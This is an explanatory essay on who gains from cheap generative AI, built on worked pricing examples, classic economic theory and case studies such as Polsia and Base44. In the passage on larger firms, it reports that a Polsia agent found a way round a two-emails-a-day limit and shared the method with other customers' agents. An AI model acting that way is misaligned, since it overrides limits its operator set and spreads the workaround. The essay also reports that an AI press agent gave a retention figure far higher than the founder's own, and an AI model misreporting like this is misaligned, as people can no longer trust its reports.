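# Who profits from cheap AI: the individuals and small firms that use it, or the companies that provide it

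## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, software code, images and other material in response to written instructions. A few companies spend heavily to train the most capable models, then sell access to anyone. A freelancer can pay about $20 a month to use models that banks and law firms also use, and one person can now finish work that used to need a team, such as building a complete piece of software.

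It is harder to say who ends up better off. Someone who spends a few cents on an AI tool to save an hour has made a very good trade, but may not keep the gain. Competitors can buy the same tool at the same price, and so can customers, who may then do the job themselves. The companies that sell the tool also have a fair idea of what it is worth to users, and can change the price.

### Creating value and keeping it

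Value creation is the total benefit that a technology or a single sale brings to everyone involved. Value capture is the share of that benefit that one party keeps.

Suppose a café owner would pay up to $300 for a new menu design, and a designer agrees to do it for $200. The owner's surplus, the value of the design minus its price, is $100. The designer spends $30 on fonts and test prints, plus four hours that another client would have paid $30 an hour for. The job therefore costs the designer $150, leaving a surplus of $50. Together they gain $150, the difference between what the menu is worth to the owner and what it costs the designer to make. The price determines how they split that total but doesn't change it. At $250, the designer would get $100 and the owner $50, while at $160 the designer would get $10 and the owner $140.

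The same split can happen between countries. The OECD, a policy research body whose members are mostly rich countries, argues in *Artificial Intelligence markets* that countries with weak AI industries can still raise their productivity by using foreign models, but it expects them to capture only a limited share of the earnings from developing AI.

The designer's $50 has a name of its own, economic profit, and economists also call it rent. It means earnings above what the same time and money would bring in their next best use. It is a good deal smaller than the figures people usually quote. The designer's revenue from the menu is $200. An accountant would report a profit of $170, since only $30 left the designer's bank account. But $120 of that $170 was available from the other client anyway, and only the last $50 is a reason to prefer this job. (Rent in this sense has nothing to do with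 leases. Almost everybody in the AI business rents something from somebody else in the ordinary way, so "economic profit" is usually the safer term.)

The price depends mostly on each side's outside option, meaning what that side can fall back on if the deal fails. If a second designer offers the café owner an equally good menu for $180, the first designer cannot charge more than $180, and the owner's surplus rises to at least $120. If the designer has a queue of clients paying $60 an hour, the four hours cost $240, and the owner must offer at least $270 or go without. If the designer then gets a tool that does half the work, the menu costs less to make, so the total gain from the sale goes up. Who keeps the increase depends on whether the owner can get the same menu elsewhere and whether the designer can get an equivalent tool elsewhere.

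### The chain from chips to customers

Several kinds of business stand between an AI chip and the person who buys something made with AI, and each pays the one before it.

The final customer pays a small business for a finished job. Often this is a solo business, meaning one person with no employees. The small business can buy AI directly from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains models and sells access to them. Or it can subscribe to a product from an application company, which runs its product on a model rented from a provider. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, is an example. The application company usually pays the provider by the amount of text the model processes.

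The provider's own large expense is computing. It needs computers to train a model and then to run the trained model each time a customer sends a request, which is called inference. Providers get much of this capacity from cloud companies, which rent out machines in their data centres and buy the processors from chip makers. The OECD cites capital spending of $400 billion by the five largest American technology firms in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, though not all of that goes on chips.

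Competition differs greatly between the two ends of the chain. Anybody can set up as a freelance writer. In 2023, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, and three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market. Given their age, and because the cloud figure covers all cloud services, these shares are a rough guide to AI in late 2026. Model providers fall in between. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, but only 8 of the 47 had a model of the highest quality available at its price.

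One provider's accounts show roughly how much of its revenue goes to suppliers of computing. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is about 57 cents of every dollar of revenue, although some of it paid for things other than answering customers' requests. After its remaining costs, the company made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, so high revenue alone doesn't prove that a company is capturing value. The loss is also inconclusive, because its size depends a good deal on what one counts as a cost. Excluding staff pay in shares and some donations of stock, Anthropic's operating margin was 15 per cent in the third quarter.

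A company can operate at more than one link in the chain. About 40 million smaller customers brought in 26 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026, and some 11,900 large customers brought in the rest. Anthropic makes some of its sales through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing, and it sells a competing model, Gemini, on the same cloud platform as Anthropic's models.

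An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Firms that use one still have to pay for computing, but they don't have to buy tokens from the company that trained it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, releases its Kimi models this way. American hosting firms such as Fireworks run one Kimi model for their own customers, and Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, built its own model on top of another.

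### What AI costs at the end of 2026

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* puts a token at roughly three to four characters, with a common short word usually taking one token and a very long word several. Providers charge less for input tokens, the text that the user sends, including any documents, than for output tokens, the text that comes back.

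Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the company's most capable generally available model for technical work. Anthropic charges $8 for a million input tokens and $40 for a million output tokens, a fifth less than the previous version cost. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the company's price list, which the programmer Simon Willison copied on the day the model came out. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that Kimi was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the Anthropic model one step below Fable.

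| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | Moonshot AI |
| Can users download the weights? | No | Yes |
| Price per million input tokens | $8 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $40 | $10 |
| Cost of 2,500 input and 2,000 output tokens | $0.10 | $0.025 |
| The provider's monthly plans for individuals | $20 (Pro), $100 (Max), and a higher tier | $19, $39, $99 and $199 |

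The second-to-last line is a worked example. A 2,500-token request holds nearly 1,900 words of notes and instructions, and 2,000 tokens of output is about 1,500 words, enough for a few versions of a short text. The exchange costs ten cents on the more expensive model and a quarter of that on the cheaper one. The cheaper model is also not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the earlier scores of proprietary models, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

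Most individuals pay for AI by the month, so they never see a token price. Anthropic includes Opus in its Pro plan but charges Pro subscribers extra for Fable, and all its plans cap the amount of use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* likewise lists more expensive plans for people who need to work with very long documents. At ten cents an exchange, a $20 subscription costs as much as 200 exchanges bought by the token, so a subscriber who uses it lightly is paying mainly for convenience.

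A page of text costs cents, but a long job can cost dollars. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* an average cost of $2.11 per task in its main set of tests, at the same low token prices. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. But agents, systems that work through a task in many steps with little supervision, use far more tokens per task than answering a simple question takes, and the OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may rise for firms that rely on them heavily. A small business that moves from drafting text to handing over whole projects can expect its AI bill to grow even while token prices fall.

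### A saving of $39.90

Suppose a freelance writer sells product pages, the descriptions of goods in an online shop, for $50 each, and each page takes an hour. The writer could earn $50 in that hour doing something else, so the page brings in exactly what it costs to make, and the economic profit is zero.

With AI, the page takes 12 minutes and $0.10 in model fees. At $50 an hour, the time is worth $10, so the page costs $10.10 instead of $50, a saving of $39.90.

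The example assumes that the customer likes the new page as much as the old one. It also values the 48 spare minutes at $50 an hour, which is right only if the writer can fill them with paid work. The ten-cent fee matters much less, because a writer who spent a dollar in fees on repeated drafts would still save $39.

Five groups could get the $39.90 or share it, and the split could change from one year to the next. The user, here the writer, gets it if she still charges $50 and also sells the time she saves. The customer gets it if other writers buy the same tool and undercut one another until the price of a page is close to its new cost. The model provider gets it if it can raise its fee towards what the tool is worth to the writer, which it can do only as far as the writer has no good alternative. A firm that already has the customers, such as the marketplace where shops find writers, gets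 it by taking a bigger commission or by offering AI-written pages itself. The suppliers of chips and computing get it if AI companies compete so hard for scarce processors and data centres that they spend the gain on them.

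## The case that cheap AI lets individuals earn more

The optimists expect the freelance writer to keep most of her $39.90, and people like her to run far bigger businesses than one person could manage before. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a "betting pool" among technology bosses on the year the first one-person company worth a billion dollars will appear. Confino (2024) reported the remark in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* and spoke to investors who thought such a company was only a matter of time. (A unicorn is a start-up worth at least a billion dollars that hasn't yet sold shares to the public.) One investor, James Currier of NFX, thought three founders more likely than one, because people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions.

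Nobody has won the bet yet, according to Emerging Europe's *Party of one*. Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, comes close. 404 Media's *Startups brag they spend more money on AI than human employees* reports that the company has two employees, seven contractors and expected revenue of $1.8 billion this year, but regulators are looking into its practices.

Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payment company Stripe, makes a more modest version of the argument. Stripe has seen rapid growth in one-person businesses with large revenues. Tedeschi says that people without business contacts or experience often didn't know how to turn an idea into a company, and that AI can now act as their business partner. He is quoted in ifeng's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article. In the same article, Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School describes a study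 of 50,000 start-ups, in which those focused on AI tended to need 25 per cent fewer employees. New companies were already getting smaller before cheap AI. J.P. Eggers of New York University told Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, that a one-year-old company had seven to nine people 15 or 20 years ago but only three or four in more recent years, partly because contractors had become easier to hire. These figures support the forecast of smaller firms but don't show that the owners earn more.

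### Cheaper starts and fewer hires

Software has a high fixed cost, one that a business pays however many customers it gets, because somebody has to write the program before anybody can buy it. In *I make $4.5 million implementing AI*, on the site Mixergy, Warner interviewed Jon Cheney. An agency had quoted Cheney $105,000 to build a social network, but he found he could build it himself with Replit, a tool that writes software from plain instructions. He went on to start an AI consultancy with $400 and says he took it to $1 million alone.

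Whether a market is worth entering depends on the fixed cost. Suppose a program earns $100 a year from each customer after running costs. If it costs $105,000 to build, it needs 1,050 customers to pay for itself within a year. If a founder can build it for $5,000, mostly the value of his own time, it needs only 50. In a trade with 200 likely customers, he would lose $85,000 in the first year at the old cost and make $15,000 at the new one. A large company would probably not bother, since $20,000 a year wouldn't cover the cost of a manager's time.

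Dana Snyder, who advises nonprofits on monthly giving, targeted a market of this kind. Nolan reports that about 93 per cent of American nonprofits are too small to afford a human consultant. Snyder has no technical background, but in six months she built a platform on Replit that takes an organisation through setting up a giving programme. She now manages most of her clients through it and is still the only full-time employee. Many of the nonprofits she wants as clients were buying no consulting, so she has no established price to undercut.

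AI can also do some of the work of a company's first employees. Maor Shlomo built Base44, a service that turns written descriptions into working software, and set up agents to sort users' feedback, look for faults and run tests. Another program turned each change in the code into a marketing post. He also built a customer-support bot, but shut it down after two weeks because he found he needed to read the complaints himself.

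Early employees often receive shares as well as pay. Eggers points out that founders who buy computing instead of hiring tend to own much more of what they build.

### Coase and the cost of coordination

People who work alone also don't have to coordinate a team. Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the usual starting point on this subject, asks why companies exist when people could buy every service they need from one another. Its answer is that using a market has costs, because the buyer has to find a supplier, learn the going price and agree a contract for each job. An employer can instead make one general agreement with a worker and then give instructions. But organising people also has costs, and each extra task gets harder to organise well as the firm grows. Coase concluded that a firm expands until doing one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

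In *Will AI Shrink Big Business' Advantages?*, Levine applies this to AI, arguing that it makes finding and dealing with outsiders cheaper, while large organisations still have the approvals and meetings that Levine calls a "tax". A solo business has almost none of these. The number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other falls from 45 in a group of ten to ten in a group of five, and to zero for one person.

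Ben Broca, who runs a company called Polsia alone, thinks speed matters more than the money. In Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, he advises founders to stop hiring and calls speed the best thing about working solo. He once managed 400 people at another company, and later started a gifting business with a friend that lost momentum because the two had to agree on every decision.

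Coase's theory does not guarantee that firms will shrink, though. He noted that most inventions lower the costs of both organising people and using markets, so whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. An AI tool that summarises meetings and keeps track of projects is far more useful to a company of 10,000 people than to someone working alone.

### Why a low price favours the user

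Providers that charge by the token charge the same rate whatever the text is for. The ten-cent exchange on Claude Fable 5.2 that produced a $50 product page could instead have produced the first draft of a $5,000 grant application, and Anthropic would still have received ten cents. To charge more for the grant application, Anthropic would need to know what the job was worth and stop the user from paying the ordinary price.

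Unlike the model provider, Polsia takes a share of what its users earn. Its AI agents set up and run small businesses for customers, who pay $50 a month plus 20 per cent of the businesses' revenue, according to henrythe9th in *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*. A customer with sales of $1,000 a month pays $250, and one with sales of $5,000 pays $1,050.

Users can also switch suppliers, so they gain when providers undercut one another. Breunig, in *What if AGI is Free?*, describes a founder who told his team never to worry about model costs. Over the next year, costs fell while usage rose, and the founder kept the value of what the team had built around the models. But Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, noted that both companies charged more for the new frontier models they released in April 2026, and that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4.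 Users who always need the newest model are less protected from price increases than those who can use last year's.

### Polsia: $10 million a year and a larger bill

Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, launched Polsia in December 2025. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *The one-person unicorn* that by March its run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $4.5 million. By May it was $10 million, or about $830,000 a month. Broca's own tools, three Anthropic subscriptions and one from OpenAI, cost him roughly $800 a month.

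Serving customers, however, was expensive. Broca told Warner, in *Polsia*, that the company's Anthropic bill had risen from $1 million a month to $1.5 million. At that run rate, Polsia was paying Anthropic between $1.20 and $1.80 for every dollar it took in. Broca had set his prices when a typical task cost about a dollar to run. As customers' programs grew more complicated, the agents spent hours looking for faults. Tasks that he sold for about a dollar then cost him $30 to $50, and one such task could use up a customer's whole monthly subscription.

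AI was therefore very cheap for Broca to use himself, but he lost heavily by reselling it at a fixed price. His customers got far more computing than they paid for, Anthropic collected its fees, and investors covered the shortfall. Polsia had raised $1 million before its launch and then another $30 million, at a valuation of $250 million, according to Chowdhry in *Polsia*. By July Broca had moved to a Chinese open-weight model, ifeng reports. He reckoned that not hiring engineers had saved him millions in salaries.

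The revenue is also less solid than the headline figure suggests. Broca told Warner that about half of new customers left in the first month and about half of the rest in the second, leaving about 25 of every 100. The AI agent that answers Polsia's press enquiries had earlier given henrythe9th a second-month retention figure of 85 per cent. NotOnKetamine, an anonymous and hostile critic, used Polsia's public data in *$30M for AISLOP* to break down a run rate of $9.7 million. Only $4.6 million of it came from subscriptions, and much of the rest was one-off purchases and money that customers were spending on advertisements.

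Broca is Polsia's only employee, but a law firm advises him, and four start-ups supply services such as secure hosting and email for his agents. He calls these partners his "proxy of employees". In Coase's terms, he buys in the market what another founder would organise inside the company. Dan Sutera, one of the founders Confino interviewed, would add a caveat to calling a company a one-person unicorn if it relied on contractors in this way.

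Polsia's customers are perhaps a better test of the argument than Broca, since they are the individuals cheap AI is supposed to help. Broca told Warner that about a tenth of their businesses had any revenue, and that the most he had seen any of them make was $3,000 or $4,000. Most of the businesses were only a few months old, and Broca says he made almost nothing from the ones he started in 2025.

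### Base44: sold within six months

Shlomo's result is much stronger. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *Solo founder, $80M exit, 6 months*, he took no outside money, spent nothing on marketing and had AI write 90 per cent of his code. Base44 went online in February 2025. Its early revenue is uncertain. Nolan reports nearly $1.5 million within a month, while Lenny's Newsletter gives an annual rate of $1 million after three weeks, or about $83,000 a month. Shlomo reported a profit of $189,000 for May, after paying for tokens. In June he sold the company to Wix, which makes website-building software, for about $80 million.

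Shlomo had eight employees when he sold Base44, according to the news report *Six-month-old, solo-owned vibe coder Base44 sells to Wix for $80M cash*. He had hired the first of them just weeks before the sale. The employees were to share $25 million of the price as retention bonuses, which leaves about $55 million for Shlomo, the only owner. He could receive up to $90 million more if Base44 meets its targets.

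Shlomo told Nolan that he sold because growing further took consumer marketing skills that Wix had and he lacked. He may also have avoided a cost problem like Broca's. Sacra reports that Base44 began 2026 with a gross margin near zero, so almost all its revenue went on the direct cost of serving customers. Base44 then launched its own model, and Wix forecast a margin of roughly 60 per cent for the second half of the year. Few solo businesses could have paid to develop their own model.

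### Larger firms can buy the same AI

A bank and a freelancer can rent the same model, but Levine argues that the freelancer stands to gain more because large firms are slow to change how they work. Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer, bought four small computers and set up five AI agents for jobs such as reading court notices, messaging clients in Spanish and drafting counterproposals. In a large organisation, a plan like Bell's would have to go through several departments first.

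Levine concedes that the delay also protects large firms from agents that do damage. Polsia had that problem when a customer asked how to get round the limit of two marketing emails a day. An agent found a way and saved the method where other customers' agents could use it, so Broca had to delete the agents' shared memory.

Large firms eventually reorganise too, and some already are. Salesforce, which sells business software, had cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 by September 2025, Emerging Europe reports. So the advantage of being small and quick may last only a year or two in some trades, but it can still be worth a great deal. Wix could have rented the same models as Shlomo, but it paid $80 million for a product that already had 250,000 users.

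### What a solo business needs besides AI

People who have done well using AI while working alone, or nearly alone, usually had other advantages too. Claire Vo was an executive at a technology company when she built an app for managing product documents and designs, at first by copying and pasting from ChatGPT. She ran it alone for nine months before hiring an engineer. It now has 100,000 users and may make over $1 million in profit this year. Vo told the Wall Street Journal that her contacts and reputation in the industry mattered most, and that people underestimate how much work it took.

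Knowledge of the trade also matters, because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. Eggers ran an experiment with Microsoft in which his MBA students tried to build start-ups with AI agents. The agents handled individual tasks well, but no student had the specialist knowledge to judge all the results.

Other founders could build a product but couldn't find anyone to pay for it. Huxiu's *AI助力一人公司创业遭遇现实困境* (2026) follows five people in China who started solo AI businesses. One, a former software architect at a large technology company, works nine or ten hours a day, six days a week, and pays 150 yuan a month for ChatGPT. After half a year he had launched two products and earned nothing. Another had come across 50 or 60 such businesses and estimated that about a fifth made a living and fewer than a tenth matched their owners' former pay. He thought the successful ones would have succeeded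 without AI. His impression is based only on people he happened to meet, but it fits what Broca saw among Polsia's customers.

A founder who finds paying customers then has to keep them. Broca expects any good idea to be copied, and believes the most automated company will beat the copycats because it can add features at almost no cost. That advantage lasts only while rivals are less automated, and they can rent the same models. Troy Johnston of Orlando, Florida, makes about $3,000 a month in profit from an app written with AI that helps people use the benefits on their credit cards. He has no employees and the profit is still growing, but he worries that somebody else could build the same app just as easily.

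## The case that competition passes the gain to customers

If somebody else can build Johnston's credit-card app as easily as he did, they can also charge less for it. Economists who doubt that cheap AI will make its users rich start from this point. A tool that anyone can rent for $20 a month lowers every seller's costs, and newcomers can set up with almost no money, a condition economists call free entry. Free entry pushes prices down towards costs.

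### What happens to the $39.90

Suppose the freelance writer is the first in her trade to use AI. Shops still pay $50 for a product page, because every other writer still needs an hour to produce one. She finishes five pages an hour, takes in $250 and pays $0.50 in model fees, so her hourly earnings rise from $50 to $249.50.

To earn that all week, she needs more customers. If she has only her usual 40 pages, she finishes them in eight hours and spends the other 32 on work that pays $50 an hour, so her week brings in $3,596 instead of $2,000. To fill the week with pages, she would have to sell 200, and the quickest way to find buyers for the extra 160 is to charge less than other writers. So the price can start to fall before a second writer has tried the tool.

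Then other writers adopt it, and people who earn $50 an hour in other trades notice how well writing pays. At $30 a page, a writer with AI still makes $149.50 an hour, so more people enter and undercut the rest. They stop entering when writing pays no better than other work, which happens when 5 × (price − $0.10) = $50, or at a price of $10.10 a page.

| Price of a page | Hourly earnings with AI | Hourly earnings without AI | Customer's saving per page |
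|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $249.50 | $50 | $0 |
| $30 | $149.50 | $30 | $20 |
| $20 | $99.50 | $20 | $30 |
| $10.10 | $50 | $10.10 | $39.90 |

The writer is back at $50 an hour and her economic profit is zero again. The customer gets the whole $39.90 gain. The writer can't go back to working without AI, since she would then earn $10.10 an hour.

### How many writers are left

Suppose 100 writers, each working 40 hours a week, used to sell 4,000 pages a week in total. With AI, 20 writers can produce that many, so the other 80 have to leave unless shops buy more. If demand doubles, there is work for 40 writers. All 100 can stay only if demand grows fivefold, to 20,000 pages, and shops would then spend $202,000 a week, compared with $200,000 before. So the trade keeps all its writers only if customers spend about as much as they used to and buy far more pages with it. That is hard to imagine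 for a shop with 500 products, but it might happen in a trade whose old prices shut out most potential customers, such as Snyder's nonprofits.

The writers who leave are no worse off in this example, because they can earn $50 an hour elsewhere. But eighty people looking for work at once might not find jobs that pay that much. If the best alternative pays only $40, the price of a page drops to $8.10 and the writers who stay earn $40 too. In the long run a writer's income depends on what she could earn in another job, and hardly at all on how good the tool is.

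Farmers went through this long before AI, in what the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane called a treadmill. Those who adopted a better method early profited until everyone else had it, and then falling crop prices or rising land prices took the gain away. Teigen's 1988 report for the US Department of Agriculture, *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, models this process, starting with 100 identical farms that each make a profit of $630. A new method leaves fewer farms producing more food at lower cost, with about the same profit per farm as before. Teigen made up many of the model's values, so only the direction of the result applies to real farms.

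The number of American farms fell from 6.8 million to 2.2 million over roughly half a century. In the five years after corn growers finished switching to hybrid seed, half the farms that had been harvesting corn, more than a million, stopped growing it. Teigen also found that price supports delayed the adjustment without raising farmers' incomes in the long run. Better jobs off the farm did raise incomes, even for the farmers who stayed.

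### Nordhaus's estimate

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the total value their innovations brought to society. They kept this little even though they can take out patents and have a head start, unlike farmers and writers who only use a new technology. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of American economists, explains the study in plain language.

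Nordhaus used figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than data on individual inventions, to estimate how much of the gain from rising productivity firms kept as extra profit and how much they passed on in lower prices. He put the innovators' initial share at about 7 per cent and judged that it shrank by about 20 per cent a year as competitors caught up. On those figures, an invention that saves $100 a year earns its maker $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than a dollar by the tenth, while the saving continues. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus made separate estimates for major industries and came to the same conclusion.

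The 2.2 per cent is an average, and a few companies kept far more. The estimate also depends on official productivity figures, which measure quality improvements poorly, and on a rate of decline that Nordhaus partly had to guess. The data end before most of today's big online platforms existed. A small share can still be a fortune, since 2.2 per cent of a trillion dollars is $22 billion. The estimate is bad news mainly for people who hope to keep most of the gain from using an invention they own no part of.

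### Carr's argument and the replies

In *IT Doesn't Matter* (2003), Nicholas Carr, then an editor at the *Harvard Business Review*, applied similar reasoning to office computers and software. He argued that a company gains an edge only from something its rivals can't have or do. When electricity was scarce, a manufacturer of nuts and bolts benefited from building its factory near the power station at Niagara Falls. Once the grid reached everyone, electricity was essential but gave nobody an advantage.

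Carr's main example from computing is American Hospital Supply, which in 1976 began letting hospitals order goods electronically. For several years no other distributor could do this, and from 1978 to 1983 its profits grew 18 per cent a year. Then personal computers and packaged software made electronic ordering easy to copy. By about 1990 the company's managers saw their ageing system as a burden. Carr advised companies to spend less on technology and let others pay for the experiments.

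The article annoyed many people in the technology industry. According to Carr's own list of reactions, a Microsoft executive said that he had access to golf clubs but was not Tiger Woods. John Seely Brown, a former chief scientist at Xerox, and the consultant John Hagel made the point more fully in a letter to the magazine, writing that everyone might be able to buy the technology but few companies knew how to reorganise their work around it. Wal-Mart had kept a productivity lead of about 40 per cent while competitors copied its methods, because it was already working on the next ones.

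Some of Carr's evidence turned out to be weak. He cited a comparison of 7,500 large companies by the consulting firm Alinean, in which the 25 best performers spent 0.8 per cent of revenue on technology and the typical company spent 3.7 per cent. Alinean's chief executive, Tom Pisello, wrote in to say that the worst performers also spent far less than average. Carr was also wrong to think in 2003 that the great expansion of computing was closer to its end than its beginning, since smartphones and cloud computing were still to come.

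His reply to the letters holds up better. He agreed that companies differ in how well they organise their work, but said the resulting advantage comes from the organising. Advantages that depend more on the technology itself disappear sooner.

In the writer's trade, both sides can be right. Suppose one writer learns to produce an equally good page in six minutes while everyone else needs 12. At $10.10 a page, she earns $100 an hour, $50 more than the others. The difference is a return on her skill, and she keeps it until others learn her method or a better model lets anyone work that fast. Frequent new models give quick learners more chances to get ahead, but they also make old methods obsolete.

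Jay Barney, a professor of strategic management, applies Carr's argument to AI. In the University of Utah's *Don’t look to AI for a competitive advantage*, he says that every firm will have to respond to AI and that it "will not be a source of competitive advantage". He and two co-authors think companies should look for an edge in their employees' creativity.

### How long a head start lasts

Early movers do make money for a while, and how long depends partly on whether established firms see the change coming. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, compares personal computers with container shipping in *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025), published by Colossus. The big computer makers ignored personal computers for years, which gave Apple time to grow. But everybody could see what containers would save, so when containers began to look practical, around 1965, every large shipping line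 bought container ships, and a price war soon followed. Neumann could name only two people who got rich from container shipping itself. Much of the gain went to companies that shipped goods, such as IKEA, whose flat-packed furniture suited containers well.

Neumann expects AI to follow the same course, because nobody is surprised by it. He is writing mainly for investors, though, and is much more optimistic about people who start businesses. He expects the winners to use AI to cut prices and sell far more, as IKEA did with cheap freight, and he thinks firms that keep the savings as profit will lose. A solo writer who follows that advice can sell only as many pages as she can check in a week.

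### What stays scarce

Some sellers can keep making a profit after everyone has the tool, because they own something else that the job requires. The economist David Teece set out the theory in 1986. A revised version of his paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, starts from the fact that an invention rarely earns money without complementary assets, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair service. When rivals can easily copy the invention, customers receive most of the benefit if anyone can get the complementary assets. But if one of those assets is hard to get, which makes it a scarce complement, its owner can take much of the profit, and in extreme cases all of it.

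A reputation can help a company overtake the inventor of a product. EMI, a British electronics and music company, invented the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to build up pictures of the inside of the body, and introduced it in America in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use it, and EMI was not set up to provide either. General Electric and a smaller rival, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and were known for reliability. They copied the scanner's main features, and by 1978 EMI had lost its lead. New government limits on hospital spending had also shrunk the market. EMI had to accept a takeover in 1979.

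Reputation helps the writer too, though less. If shops know that her pages are accurate and will pay her $15 when strangers charge $10.10, she earns $74.50 an hour. Claire Vo credited her app's success mostly to her reputation in her industry.

A licence keeps competitors out by law. Scott Bell's AI agents can draft a counterproposal in a bankruptcy case, and anyone can rent similar agents, but only a lawyer can represent the client in court. Teece notes that firms can rarely get complete control of an asset without government help.

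A licence is worth less if AI lets each holder do far more work. Suppose the law allowed only 40 writers to produce pages for medicines, and with AI they could write 8,000 pages a week. If shops wanted all 8,000 at $30 each, the price would stay at $30, and the shop would get $20 of the saving on each page and the writer $19.90. If shops wanted only 3,000 pages however low the price went, each writer would need to work only 15 hours a week to supply them. The writers would then compete for the work, and the price would fall to $10.10 despite the licence.

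Private data can also stay scarce. Colossus gives the example of Bloomberg, which sells current financial information that is hard to reproduce. Neumann expects widely available facts to be worth very little as training material, but data like Bloomberg's to keep its value. A solo consultant with ten years of records showing which fundraising letters brought in donations has scarce data on a smaller scale. Rivals can rent the model she uses, but they would have to build up their own records.

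### The seller is also a customer

Customers can use AI too. A shop owner whose time is worth $30 an hour, and who needs 20 minutes to make a page with AI, can produce one for $10.10. Even if the writer were the only one in town, she could not charge that owner much more than this unless her pages were better.

The same change also helps her as a buyer. Suppose she used to pay other people $50 each for 20 small jobs a year, such as a logo or a translation, and can now do each one herself for $10.10. She saves $798 a year, and more competition in her own trade doesn't reduce that saving. Neumann expects consumers to be the biggest winners from AI for a similar reason, as medical care, education and advice get cheaper. He expects services that must be provided in person to cost more.

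A consumer's gain can be much smaller than a worker's loss. If the writer had to leave her trade for a job that paid $40 an hour, she would earn $18,000 less over a year of 1,800 working hours, more than 20 times what she saved on logos and translations.

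## The case that model providers take the gain

In the writer's trade, shops ended up with the whole $39.90 because writers undercut one another and the model fee stayed at ten cents. But the provider is free to raise that fee. A company whose product saves $40 of work on every page would want to charge much more than ten cents, and the argument that AI companies will take the gain is mostly about how much more they can get.

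### The most a writer would pay

Suppose only one company sells a model that can write product pages. A writer whose time is worth $50 an hour takes an hour to write a page by hand. With the model she takes 12 minutes, worth $10, and pays the company a fee. She saves money with the model if the fee is under $40 a page, and goes back to working by hand if it is higher.

Competition among writers pushes the price of a page down to $10 plus the fee. If the fee is $40, shops pay $50 a page and writers earn $50 an hour, as they did before AI, and the provider takes the entire gain. Writers pass any increase in the fee on to the shops. Banerjee and Wang (2026) find something similar in *The Reverse Big Push*, which models service firms that compete with a generic service anyone can produce with AI. When the price of using AI goes up, the firms' AI costs and the prices they can charge rise in the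 same proportion, so they keep the same share of each sale after paying for the AI.

Now suppose anyone can also download an open-weight model that is slightly worse. The writer has more to correct with it, so a page takes 15 minutes of her time, worth $12.50, plus $0.02 of computing, for a total of $12.52. With the better model, her time costs $10 a page, so she will pay at most $2.52 a page to use it.

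| The writer's next best option | Cost of a page that way | Most the provider can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | $50.00 | $40.00 |
| An open-weight model that takes 15 minutes | $12.52 | $2.52 |
| An equally good model from a rival, at $0.10 | $10.10 | $0.10 |

A provider can charge a premium for how much better its model is than the next best option. The $2.52 is the two cents it costs to run the open model plus $2.50 for the three extra minutes the better model saves. The provider's model saves 48 minutes compared with working by hand, but nobody will pay a premium for 45 of them because the open model saves those too.

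*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats competition between providers in the same way. A rival provider, a possible newcomer or an open-weight model changes the fee by improving the customer's outside option, and the rival offers to charge only what it costs to run its own model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight releases limit what closed providers can charge even if no customer switches. It cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored what other Chinese providers charge since early 2025, including for users who never left their old supplier.

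The actual fee of ten cents is only a twenty-fifth of $2.52, partly because other leading companies sell models nearly as good, which puts the writer closer to the bottom row of the table. Another reason is that providers charge the same token prices for every purpose. To collect $2.52 on a product page, Anthropic would have to charge about $200 per million input tokens and $1,000 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and most people who use the model for less valuable work would stop. To get near the cap, a provider has to charge more for some work without losing the rest.

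### Charging more where the work is worth more

Providers can take more of the gain by charging separately for access and use. Suppose a writer produces 100 pages a month, for which she would pay up to $2.52 each, and also has 100 small jobs, such as replies to customers, for which she would pay up to 50 cents each. Each request costs the provider ten cents to serve. At $2.52 per request, she uses the model only for pages, and the provider makes $242. If it charges ten cents per request plus a monthly access fee, she uses the model for everything and would pay a fee of up to $282. By charging the full $282, the provider makes $40 more, and she is no worse off.

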